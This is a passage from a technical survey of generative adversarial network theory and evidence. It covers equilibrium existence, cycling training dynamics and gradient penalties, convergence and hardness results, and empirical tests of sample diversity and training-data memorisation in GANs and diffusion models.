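Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein distance may be too strict a goal, and that closeness should instead be defined by what efficient tests can detect. They reason that if no polynomial-time procedure can distinguish the generated images from real ones, the images should serve for every downstream use, since those uses presumably run in polynomial time too. With a 100-bit seed, the generator can produce up to $10^{30}$ different images, so nobody would notice repeats. But training has access only to its own discriminator, which can fall far short of the best efficient test. In the 50-bit experiment, four trained networks missed a difference that solving about 128 small linear systems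 would reveal.

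## Does training reach the generator that the theorems describe?

The bounds so far take the optimisation error $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ as given or set it to zero. In practice, both networks change together by small gradient steps, and neither is optimal during training. Proving that $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is small would require showing that training can settle near the best generator and that gradient steps lead there.

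### An equilibrium made of many generators

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If $V(G,D)$ is the objective, which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises, the pair $(G^*, D^*)$ is an equilibrium when

$$V(G^*, D) \ \le\ V(G^*, D^*) \ \le\ V(G, D^*) \quad \text{for every } G \text{ and } D .$$

A generator that reproduces the data exactly forms an equilibrium with a discriminator that gives every input the same score. In training, however, the data are a sample, so this generator copies the training set.

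Arora and colleagues looked for an equilibrium that does not depend on the target. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to another, and only a random mixture of the three is stable. Arora and colleagues therefore let the generator be a mixture, which picks one of several networks at random for each image.

Suppose that a generator network can ignore its noise and output any single image. Drawing an image $x$ from $P$ and then running the network that outputs $x$ reproduces $P$, so an infinite mixture of networks wins the game. A finite mixture does nearly as well. If one draws $T$ networks at random from the infinite mixture, Hoeffding's inequality and a net over the discriminators show that no discriminator gains more than $\varepsilon$ once

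$$T = \frac{C\Delta^2\, p \log(L L' L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $L'$ limits how fast a discriminator's score changes with the image and the other symbols are those of the covering theorem. The discriminator that always answers 1/2 gets $2\phi(1/2)$ against any generator. This discriminator and the mixture therefore form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching.

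Since each of the $T$ networks outputs one image, the mixture is a stored set of $T$ images. For discriminators with a million parameters, it is the set of 520 million images from the covering argument. Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why generators usually win against their discriminators, whatever the data. The theorem explains how a generator could win without learning $P$.

A single larger network can imitate the mixture, which makes the equilibrium pure, meaning neither player randomises over networks. The larger network runs all $T$ generators on the same noise and uses one extra Gaussian input to choose among them. Cut points divide the Gaussian into $T$ intervals of equal probability, and a small two-layer network computes a switch for each interval that is 1 inside it and 0 outside, apart from narrow ramps at the edges. If a generator's switch is 0, the network adds a large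 negative number to the inputs of that generator's final ReLU units, so it outputs zero. The last layer sums the outputs.

This requires on the order of $p^2$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors and the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$. In the example, 520 million networks with a million weights each have about $5 \times 10^{14}$ weights in total, far more than the 1.6 trillion needed to store the images directly.

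Arora and colleagues also tested small mixtures in practice with MIX+GAN, which trains up to five generators and five discriminators together, with adjustable weights that set how often each is used. Some weights tended to shrink towards zero, so the researchers added a penalty for uneven weights. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five DCGANs had an inception score of 7.72. A single DCGAN scored 7.16, and one about five times larger, tuned over 27 settings, scored 7.34. Real images scored 11.24. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and a different design, S-GAN, already scored 8.59 at the time. Five networks are far too few for the theorem to apply, so the improvement is weak evidence for the theorem's explanation.

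### Games without an equilibrium

Generators used in practice are often too restricted to copy the sample, for instance because of spectral normalisation. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that the game may then have no equilibrium. Their data come from $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ with $\sigma > 1$, and the generator is $Wz + u$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and the spectral norm of $W$ is at most 1. The generator can therefore shift its output freely without ever matching the spread of the data. In this setting, no equilibrium exists for the 2014 GAN with an unrestricted discriminator, for the squared Wasserstein-2 objective, or for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN in one dimension.

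The quadratic GAN shows why. In one dimension, let the data have standard deviation 2, and let the generator have mean $u$ and standard deviation $t \le 1$. With the discriminator parameter $a$ from before, the objective is

$$V = 4(1-a) - \Big(\frac1a - 1\Big)(t^2 + u^2) .$$

The best generator has $t = 1$ and $u = 0$, at a squared distance of 1 from the data, and the best discriminator against it has $a = 1/2$. But with $a$ fixed at 1/2, the objective is $2 - t^2 - u^2$. The generator can lower it from 1 to −3 by moving its mean $u$ to 2, although this increases the true squared distance to 5. The generator's outputs are too close to zero, so the discriminator gives high scores to outputs far from zero, whether they come from a wider spread or a shifted mean.

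Farnia and Ozdaglar also give a case in which an equilibrium exists. If $\sigma < 1$ and the generator has to spread its output too widely, the best discriminator gives higher scores to outputs close to zero, and the best generator cannot do better by shifting its output.

The statistical bounds still hold without an equilibrium, because they concern the generator that minimises the distance when the discriminator is optimal for each generator. That generator still exists in the example, and training can stay near it if the discriminator learns fast enough. Suppose the discriminator has an additional linear term $bx$ and both players take small gradient steps. Linearising the steps around the best generator shows that a small shift in the mean dies out if the discriminator's learning rate is more than twice the generator's, and grows if it is less than twice.

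Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether real GANs end up at an equilibrium. They trained three standard types on MNIST digits and CelebA faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium the objective could not have fallen, but in all six experiments it fell quickly and the images lost their quality. These GANs had produced good images without reaching even a local equilibrium. The test cannot show whether an equilibrium existed somewhere else.

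Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker kind of equilibrium, called proximal, in which the discriminator can adjust within a limited range before the objective is evaluated. They prove that the best generator of a Wasserstein GAN is always part of such an equilibrium if the discriminator can be any function that the Wasserstein distance allows.

### Training that goes in circles

Training can fail even when an equilibrium exists and the generator can match the data. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the data are three points on a circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°, each with probability 1/3. The generator picks one of three adjustable points at random. The discriminator is the average of three narrow bumps of height 1, each centred on an adjustable angle. The players take turns making their best possible response to each other.

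Suppose the generator's three points all start at 0°. A bump gains most at an angle with data but no generated output, so each bump goes to 120° or 240°. With three bumps and two angles, one angle, say 120°, gets at least two bumps. The generator then does best by moving all three points to 120°. If the third bump is at 240°, this move changes the objective from 1/3 to −1/3. The bumps then move to 0° and 240°. Arora and colleagues proved that this continues forever, with all three generated points moving together to near a different data point each turn.

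Small steps do not always help. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a game with two parameters, called the Dirac-GAN. The real data are always 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator is the line $\psi x$. The generator can match the data with $\theta = 0$, a single data point shows the whole distribution, and lines separate these distributions as well as unrestricted functions do. Any failure is therefore due to optimisation, not to the generator class, the sample or the discriminator class.

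The objective is $f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$, where $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the 2014 GAN. In this convention the discriminator gives generated points the higher score. With very small steps, the parameters follow

$$\dot\theta = -f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta ,$$

where the dots are rates of change over training time. The rate of change of $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ is $2\theta\dot\theta + 2\psi\dot\psi$, and the two terms cancel. The parameters therefore move around a circle and never get closer to the equilibrium at $\theta = \psi = 0$. When the generator reaches the right answer, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and carries the generator past it.

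Finite step sizes can make this worse. With $f(t) = t$ and simultaneous updates of size $h$, each step multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2$. For $h = 0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. In Mescheder and colleagues' experiments, the parameters stay in a stable cycle when the players alternate updates. Wasserstein GANs with a fixed number of critic steps per generator step do not generally converge either, because the critic's best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as $\theta$ changes sign. The usual gradient penalty does not fix this, because it pushes the critic's slope towards 1 while the equilibrium requires a slope of 0.

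### Friction

A penalty that pushes the slope towards zero does work. For the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues subtract $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective, which adds $-\gamma\psi$ to $\dot\psi$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\theta^2 + \psi^2}{2} = -\gamma\psi^2 ,$$

so the penalty acts like friction on a pendulum. Near the equilibrium, the behaviour depends on the eigenvalues

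$$-\frac\gamma2 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2} .$$

An imaginary part means rotation, and the negative real part gives the rate at which the distance shrinks. For the 2014 objective, $f'(0) = 1/2$, which gives the values below.

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals in at rate 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Approaches at rate 0.5, no rotation |
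| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | Approaches at rate 0.025, no rotation |

If the penalty is too strong, the discriminator becomes so flat that the generator hardly moves. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs, as Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed for a different reason, also makes training converge in this example.

The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case of data on a thin surface. According to Mescheder and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter showed that, under suitable assumptions, unpenalised training converges near an equilibrium if the real and generated distributions have densities. When the data lie on a thin surface, the objective does not force the discriminator to be flat in directions that lead away from the surface, so its slope in those directions can push even a perfect generator off the data. Mescheder and colleagues' penalty R1 is $\gamma/2$ times the average squared slope of the discriminator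 at real images, and R2 is the same quantity at generated images.

They proved that with either penalty and small enough learning rates, training converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires that some generator in the class produces the data distribution exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small deviation from it, and that training starts close enough to the equilibrium, though it gives no estimate of how close. In experiments, unpenalised training quickly collapsed on ImageNet and on faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels, while training with R1 remained stable.

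Both penalties remain in use. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) approximates them by comparing the discriminator's scores at nearby points, because the exact calculation requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) studies them with a loss that compares each real image with a generated one. Training with this loss does not always converge without a penalty. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) penalizes the generator instead, pulling its weights towards their running average. In the Dirac-GAN, any positive strength of this penalty makes the equilibrium locally stable.

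### Convergence theory since 2025

Global convergence proofs usually assume that the objective is convex in the generator's parameters and concave in the discriminator's. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that neural networks satisfy neither condition. Recent work has tried to weaken these assumptions.

A popular substitute for convexity is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires a function's squared slope to be at least proportional to its height above the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent converges under this condition. Mourrat (2026, *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*) constructed a smooth function of two variables that satisfies the condition for both players and has a single saddle point, but on which training cycles forever from a whole region of starting points.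 Even strong convexity in one of the variables does not prevent this. Training does converge if it starts close enough to the saddle point, and other proofs show that modified versions of it converge when one player moves much faster than the other.

Close to its saddle point, Mourrat's function is an ordinary damped game that spirals inward, but endless cycles begin farther out. Local convergence results such as the one for R1 may therefore not rule out cycling farther from the saddle point. However, Mourrat's function is not a GAN objective, and the proof covers only infinitely small steps.

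*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves, without requiring convexity in the weights, that a gradient method approaches an equilibrium when the players are wide neural networks and the objective is strongly convex and concave in the networks' outputs. The hidden layers need a width of order $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs, up to logarithms and a factor for the curvature. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 inputs, $n^3/d$ is about 40 billion. The condition on the outputs is also hard to meet in a GAN, because the discriminator takes the generator's output as its input, and its score is usually neither convex nor concave in that input.

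Other proofs leave out the networks and study the distributions directly. *On gradient descent-ascent flows in metric spaces* (2025) proves that gradient descent-ascent flows on distributions converge exponentially, again for strongly convex-concave objectives. Mourrat reports that such flows have since been shown not to always converge in games with an entropy term but without convexity. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) proves a faster rate for a method that keeps pulling the parameters back towards their starting point. An AI agent at Google DeepMind found the proof and wrote it in Lean. The result does not cover the non-convex games that arise in GAN training.

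### Generators that training provably learns

A few results cover the whole process, from random samples through gradient steps to a generator close to the target. In *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs*, the target is the distribution of $\phi(A^*z)$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise, $A^*$ is an unknown matrix and $\phi$ is an activation such as tanh. The generator has the same form, $\phi(Az)$. The discriminator is a quadratic function $x^\top V x$, with a penalty $\tfrac12\|V\|_F^2$ that limits the size of $V$.

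With this penalty, a single gradient step of size 1 takes the discriminator to its optimum. What remains for the generator is ordinary minimisation of

$$g(A) = \tfrac12\, \Big\| \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(Az)\phi(Az)^\top\big] \Big\|_F^2 ,$$

the squared difference between the second moments of the real and generated data. The game can no longer cycle because the discriminator is always optimal.

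For this class of generators, matching second moments is enough to match the distribution. If $a_j$ and $a_k$ are two rows of $A$, scaled to length 1, then the average of $\phi(a_j \cdot z)\phi(a_k \cdot z)$ is a power series in $a_j \cdot a_k$ with nonnegative coefficients. For an odd activation such as tanh, the series contains only odd powers, so it increases with $a_j \cdot a_k$, and each second moment determines the angle between two rows. A simpler discriminator finds the row lengths beforehand, and the lengths and angles together determine the distribution. Although the objective $g$ is not convex, gradient descent with a little noise can settle only at a global minimum.

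The theorem requires on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, for an error of $\varepsilon$ in the matrix $AA^\top$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and constants of 1, that is 10 million samples for $d = 10$ and a trillion for $d = 100$. The guarantee also holds only if the target has the assumed form.

The same paper shows that without such structure, even deciding whether a stationary point exists can be NP-hard. This holds for games of the form $\min_x \max_y \sum_i \phi(A_i x + b_i) \cdot y$ with ReLU activations, which combine one layer of neurons with a linear opponent.

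Allen-Zhu and Li (2021), in *Forward Super-Resolution*, proved a result for deeper generators. Their target is an unknown ReLU network with a fixed number of layers. A linear map from each hidden layer gives a version of the image, with higher resolution at later layers. They assume that only a few hidden units are active in any patch, and that units in the same patch are rarely active together. Patches can depend on each other in any way, so the overall layout of the image can still be complicated.

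Their algorithm learns one resolution at a time:

- **Visual features.** A discriminator with one hidden layer compares averages of image patches in which a given feature is active, and the generator matches them.
- **Lowest resolution.** Other discriminators compare how often and how strongly each hidden unit fires, and then how pairs of units fire together. Because the units come from Gaussian noise, this information is enough to determine their joint distribution.
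- **Higher resolutions.** A discriminator with three hidden layers sees each image at two resolutions and compares how the fine patches follow from the coarse ones. Each patch can be learned separately, which makes this far easier than generating the full image from nothing.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with high probability, the final generator is within $\varepsilon$ of the target in Wasserstein-2 distance after a number of steps and samples polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. They do not specify the exponents, so the theorem gives no usable sample size.

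Unlike ordinary GAN training, the procedure trains on every image at every resolution, sets each output layer's starting weights using an estimate from the data's covariance, and periodically copies weights from the generator to the discriminators. The proof also uses different discriminators for different parts of the generator, and Allen-Zhu and Li leave the analysis of a single discriminator open. To support their assumptions, they trained DCGAN-style generators on photographs and found that the hidden units became sparse without any penalty encouraging it. Statistics of small patches began to match the data after about ten passes, which suggests that real GANs also match moments early in training.

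### Why some such assumption is necessary

*Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) gives strong evidence that no efficient method can learn every small generator. The generators it studies are ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, given Gaussian noise as input, where each output is a sum of only about $\log d/\log\log d$ neurons. The paper considers statistical query algorithms, which can access the data only through averages of bounded functions they choose, each accurate to within some tolerance. GAN training with large batches broadly fits this model, since the real data affect the networks only through averages.

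The hard target distribution has a secret direction in $d$-dimensional space. The data are exactly Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to it, but along it they follow a clearly different distribution whose low-order moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on) nearly equal those of a Gaussian. A query that does not already point close to the secret direction gets almost the same answer as it would for pure Gaussian noise. The number of queries needed grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, even if the learner may return any distribution, not only one generated by a network of the assumed form.

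The difficulty is computational. With unlimited computing power, a learner could project a moderate sample onto every direction in a fine grid and find the one along which the data do not look Gaussian. The theorem does not contradict the sample sizes in the statistical bounds, because those bounds don't limit the time needed to find the generator. It is also consistent with the positive results, since the generators $\phi(Az)$ have no hidden layer, and Allen-Zhu and Li's result allows several but assumes sparse units and low-resolution copies of the data.

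Unlike the cryptographic result on look-alike generators, this one does not require the learner to be a GAN with a Lipschitz discriminator. But it shows hardness only for worst-case target distributions, and photographs may be much easier. This kind of hardness is not limited to neural generators. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) proves that, for distributions over strings of ±1 values that influence one another in pairs, learning to produce new samples can be computationally hard even where an efficient algorithm can recover the distribution's parameters from data.

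## What do tests of trained GANs show about diversity and memorisation?

The theorems show that a GAN can reach a low loss while producing too few different images or copying its training examples, but they don't show whether training leads to either failure. Researchers have tested trained GANs for both, starting with a test based on the birthday paradox.

### Counting images by looking for repeats

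In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half. In general, $s$ draws from $N$ equally likely images contain a duplicate with probability of about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)} ,$$

so duplicates become likely once $s$ is close to $\sqrt N$. Arora and Zhang used this to estimate $N$, the size of the generator's support. They generated a batch of $s$ images, had a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected those pairs by eye for duplicates. If about half of all batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate, they put the support at roughly $s^2$. Solving the formula exactly gives $s^2/(2\ln 2)$, or $0.72\,s^2$. With $s = 400$, the rough rule gives 160,000 images and the exact formula about 115,000.

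A generator with continuous noise can produce infinitely many images, so the test counts near-duplicates. For CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, Arora and Zhang measured similarity by the distance between pixel values, which works because the faces are aligned. For CIFAR-10, they compared features computed by a trained image classifier. They could only find more duplicates with a better similarity measure, so they treat their estimates as upper bounds.

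| Model | Images | Batch with even odds of a duplicate | $s^2$ | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
| MIX+GAN with three DCGANs | Faces | 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
| ALI | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 | 180,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Dogs | 300 | 90,000 | 65,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Horses | 200 | 40,000 | 29,000 |
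| Stacked GAN | Cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 | 7,200 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars, frogs | 50 | 2,500 | 1,800 |

The DCGAN's estimated support is smaller than its training set. ALI's is about five times the size of the training set, but Arora and Zhang consider this still far below the variety of human faces. For cars and frogs, the Stacked GAN seems to produce fewer distinct images than the 5,000 training examples per class. The closest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates among the generated images, so the duplicates were not copies of training data.

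The test did not work in every case. On bedroom photographs, the most similar DCGAN outputs were corrupted images that shared one noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. The remaining pairs did not look alike. Images from variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model, were too blurry to judge.

Uneven probabilities can also make the test misleading. Suppose a generator outputs one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous variety. A batch of 20 then contains a duplicate with probability 0.61, which suggests a support of at most 400 images. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of training. That is fair, but the test then measures how concentrated the distribution is, not how many images it contains. Arora and Zhang also state a theorem that uses the duplicate rate to put an upper limit on the number of images that carry nearly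 all the probability, but examples like this one contradict it.

Duplicates do give a lower limit on how many images make up a given share of a GAN's output. If $N$ images together have probability $\rho$, a batch of $s$ contains a duplicate with probability at least about $1 - e^{-\rho^2 s^2/(2N)}$. (The printed version has $\rho$ in place of $\rho^2$.) For the DCGAN, at least about 29,000 images are therefore needed to account for half of its output, if duplicates were judged correctly.

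*Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* (2020) applied the test to simulated physics events and set its threshold for a duplicate from similarities within the training data. It concluded that the estimates depend strongly on how a duplicate is defined. Arora and Zhang's 2017 paper gives no comparable count of duplicates among real photographs, so it doesn't show how often they would have called two real faces duplicates.

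Arora and colleagues kept the test and the conclusion that the support is fairly low in the 2018 conference version, written with Risteski. A 2018 survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, gives that version's estimates of the support size as 640,000 and 1 million. The lower estimate corresponds to even odds of a duplicate among 800 samples instead of 400.

### Changing the discriminator's size

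The covering argument suggests that a generator's variety grows with the size of its discriminator. Arora and Zhang tested this by training DCGANs on faces, varying only the discriminator's width, over a 64-fold range in its number of weights. The estimated support size grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off, possibly because the depth would have had to grow too.

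This trend agrees with the theory, but the earlier figure for a million parameters, 520 million images, is more than 3,000 times the DCGAN's estimate. The 520 million figure is only an upper limit, and the discriminator in training may be much weaker than the best one in its class. A larger discriminator could also produce the same trend by giving the generator better guidance. Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude and say it needs repeating on a larger scale.

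### Training a classifier on generated images

Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, trained five kinds of GAN on CelebA faces and on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and other scenes. In one test, the training set had equal numbers of images from several classes, but the GAN did not see the labels. A classifier trained on real images then labelled the GAN's output, so the test did not depend on judging duplicates by eye. All the GANs produced some classes far more often than others, and when the training set had five classes of scene, some nearly disappeared. The dominant class often changed during training, but the imbalance remained.

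A harder test checks for variety within a class. Santurkar and colleagues trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on unsmiling faces, then trained a classifier on the output of both and tested it on real photographs. A classifier trained on real data agreed with the intended labels for 93% to 98% of the generated faces, so most of the images clearly showed the right expression.

| Training data for the classifier | Accuracy, linear classifier | Accuracy, 32-layer network |
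|---|---|---|
| 156,160 real images | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| 610 real images | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| 152 real images | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| Wasserstein GAN | 83.4% | 65.3% |
| ALI | 80.1% | 55.8% |
| DCGAN | 77.1% | 63.3% |
| Improved GAN | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| BEGAN | 69.5% | 64.1% |

The deep network performed better when trained on 152 real images than on 156,160 images from any of the GANs. Training the linear classifier on ten times as many generated images barely improved its accuracy, with the largest gain, from 80.1% to 82.4%, coming from ALI's images.

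Santurkar and colleagues attribute the gap to missing variety at the edges of the distribution, which they call boundary distortion. They found a similar effect when they trained a GAN on a 75-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The GAN's output had much more variance in some directions than in others.

Because each class came from a separate GAN, the deep network could instead have learned to tell the two generators apart by their characteristic flaws, which real photographs lack. The linear classifier has less capacity to exploit such flaws, and its results are more moderate. The test also can't detect copying, since a GAN that memorised its training set would do very well on it.

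### Scores that copying can win

Most researchers compare GANs using automatic scores. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features for each set. Then

$$\mathrm{FID} = |\mu_r - \mu_g|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big) ,$$

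where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated, and lower is better. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. FID therefore misses any difference that leaves the mean and covariance of the features unchanged, just as quadratic discriminators could not distinguish a fair coin from a Gaussian. It also rewards copying. The usual procedure compares 50,000 generated images with the training set itself, so a generator that replays the training set scores close to zero.

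Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, found that stored training images can score better than a GAN's samples. On CIFAR-10, a Wasserstein GAN had an FID of 38.6 against held-out test images, while the training set had 5.63 (lower is better). On a dataset of small ImageNet pictures, storing 1,024 training images was enough to beat a GAN on FID, and storing 32 was enough to beat it on the inception score.

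They trace this to the birthday paradox. If a score is computed from only $m$ generated images, a generator that stores $m^2$ images will probably produce no repeats in that sample, so the score can't reliably distinguish it from a generator with unlimited variety. A useful score must therefore use many more generated images than there are training images.

Their alternative is to measure a neural net distance after training. They freeze the generator, train a new critic from scratch to separate its output from held-out images, and use the critic's final loss as the score. The critic trains on 25 million generated images, enough to learn the individual images of a generator that stores only 50,000. On CIFAR-10 the GAN scored 12.97, better than the 14.62 for the stored training set (lower is better).

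As the covering argument predicts, a smaller critic reduced the number of stored images needed to beat the GAN. On ImageNet, it took more than a million stored images under the full critic but 32,768 under a critic with a quarter as many channels per layer, and so roughly a sixteenth of the weights. The stored images are real photographs, so the generator's training can't explain the difference.

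Beating the copied training set is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because the critic resembles the discriminator that trained the GAN. PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder, which were trained by other methods, scored 16.17 and 18.11, worse than copying. Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour GANs. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that neural net distance is not robust to memorisation either. It proposes that a larger set of real images should score better than a smaller one, and finds that neural net distance, the inception score and precision-recall all fail this test.

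Recall is meant to measure variety directly. The usual version surrounds each generated image's features with a ball that just reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour, and recall is the fraction of real images whose features fall inside at least one ball. Precision, its companion metric, swaps the roles of real and generated images. Recall ignores how often each kind of image appears. If the real data are tosses of a fair coin, recorded as +1 or −1, a generator that outputs +1 on 99% of tosses and −1 on the rest has perfect recall, although its Wasserstein distance from the real distribution is 0.98. Copying the training set also gives high recall.

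### When the training set is small

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, tested directly whether GANs copy their training images. They trained two leading GANs of the time, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, on subsets of 200 to 30,000 images of faces, flowers and bedrooms. For each trained GAN, they generated 1,024 images and counted those that nearly matched a training image pixel by pixel. Earlier studies had found little copying without changes to the training procedure, but GANs trained on the smallest subsets produced almost exact copies under standard training.

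The share of copies fell steadily as the data grew. Feng and colleagues describe the decline as exponential in both dataset size and complexity, but their fitted formula is exponential only in the estimated intrinsic dimension. In the number of images it follows a power law, which declines more slowly. They also used the smallest subset to predict how many images would be needed to keep copying below a given level. The typical error was about 1,600 images, but for BigGAN on bedrooms the prediction was off by about 15 million. Because the pixel comparison misses copies that are shifted or recoloured, it probably undercounts copying.

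In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, human ratings of image quality followed a U-shape as the training set grew. Quality was high when the GAN copied its training images, fell when there were too many images to copy but too few to learn from, and rose again with more data.

A generator trained on less data can produce output that is further from its training examples. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) trained a mixture of three generators and three discriminators on a mixture of three Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions. With smaller training sets, the output was further from the training set and worse by every measure.

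Overfitting in the discriminator can make a GAN's images worse when training data is limited. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a face dataset. Every run began the same way, but the FID eventually stopped improving and began to rise, sooner when there were fewer images. At the same time, the discriminator's scores for real and generated images drifted apart, and its scores for held-out real images moved towards those for generated ones. The discriminator had learned to recognise the training set, so its feedback no longer guided the generator towards realistic images.

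The covering bounds suggest using a smaller discriminator, since the required sample grows with the number of parameters. Karras and colleagues tried this, but it generally made the images worse and did not prevent overfitting. They succeeded instead by distorting every image the discriminator received, real or generated, with random flips, rotations, colour changes and similar operations.

The distortions must not hide differences between the distributions. Reversing each coin toss with probability 1/2 before the discriminator sees it makes every generator look like a fair coin. With a probability of 0.4, the difference between the two means shrinks to a fifth but does not vanish, so only the correct generator matches. Karras and colleagues proved that distortions are safe if one could, in principle, recover the original distribution from the distorted one.

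Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) increases the distortion of the images shown to the discriminator when it gives positive scores to more than about 80% of the training images, and reduces it otherwise. Without ADA, quality and variety were generally poor with fewer than 30,000 faces, while with ADA they remained reasonable with 5,000. On CIFAR-10, ADA lowered the FID of a class-conditional GAN from 6.96 to 3.49, which suggests that 50,000 images had been too few for the unmodified method. With 140,000 faces, however, every fixed distortion tested made the results worse. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still presents ADA as a remedy for discriminator overfitting.

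FID becomes unreliable on small training sets. Karras and colleagues simulated a generator that outputs random training images and found that its FID is close to zero with 20,000 or more images, but that sampling error dominates the score with 2,000 or fewer. A GAN trained with ADA on 1,000 faces had the same FID as this copying generator.

### Copying in GANs and diffusion models

Recent studies of copying focus on diffusion models, also known as score-based models. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found that the widely used diffusion model Stable Diffusion reproduces some of its training images, and noted that earlier GAN studies had not found such copying. But GANs can also copy, as Feng and colleagues showed with small datasets. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites a study in which GANs trained on faces occasionally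 reproduced training examples.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, compared diffusion models with GANs on medical scans. They trained a network to recognise copies even after rotations, flips or changes in contrast. They set its threshold so that about 5% of training images would count as memorised when compared with unseen real scans. With 10,000 chest X-rays, a diffusion model reproduced 32.6% of the training images, and 54.5% of its outputs were copies. A GAN called proj-GAN produced essentially no copies, and radiologists gave its images ratings close to the diffusion model's.

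On three-dimensional scans, the copy detector flagged some output from another GAN, CCE-GAN, but its images were unrealistic and mostly shared only coarse features with the training scans. The diffusion models copied heavily on these datasets, which had between 242 and 1,000 training scans. A low rate of copying does not show that a GAN's output is varied, since a GAN that always produced the same X-ray, one not in its training data, would also make no copies.

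*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) links the difference to the training objectives. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct training images from noisy versions, and with enough capacity its best solution reproduces the training set. The ideal GAN solution on a finite sample can also copy that sample, but the generator learns about the training images only through the discriminator's feedback, which may convey too little detail to reproduce them. Scardace and colleagues conclude from recent work that copying is not limited to one architecture. Small or repetitive datasets, duplicate images, wide networks and long training all increase it.

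*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) discusses a conjecture that diffusion models produce better images partly because they memorise more. The X-ray comparison is a partial counterexample. Proj-GAN came close to the diffusion model in quality with almost no copying, although the diffusion model was still rated higher.

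## How much of the practical success of GANs do the bounds explain?

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in most image generators, but they need many steps to make an image, while a GAN needs only one. Adversarial training has therefore returned as a way to speed up diffusion models, and GANs trained from scratch have also improved. A bound could explain these results only if it applied to the networks, samples and training runs that produced them.

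### R3GAN

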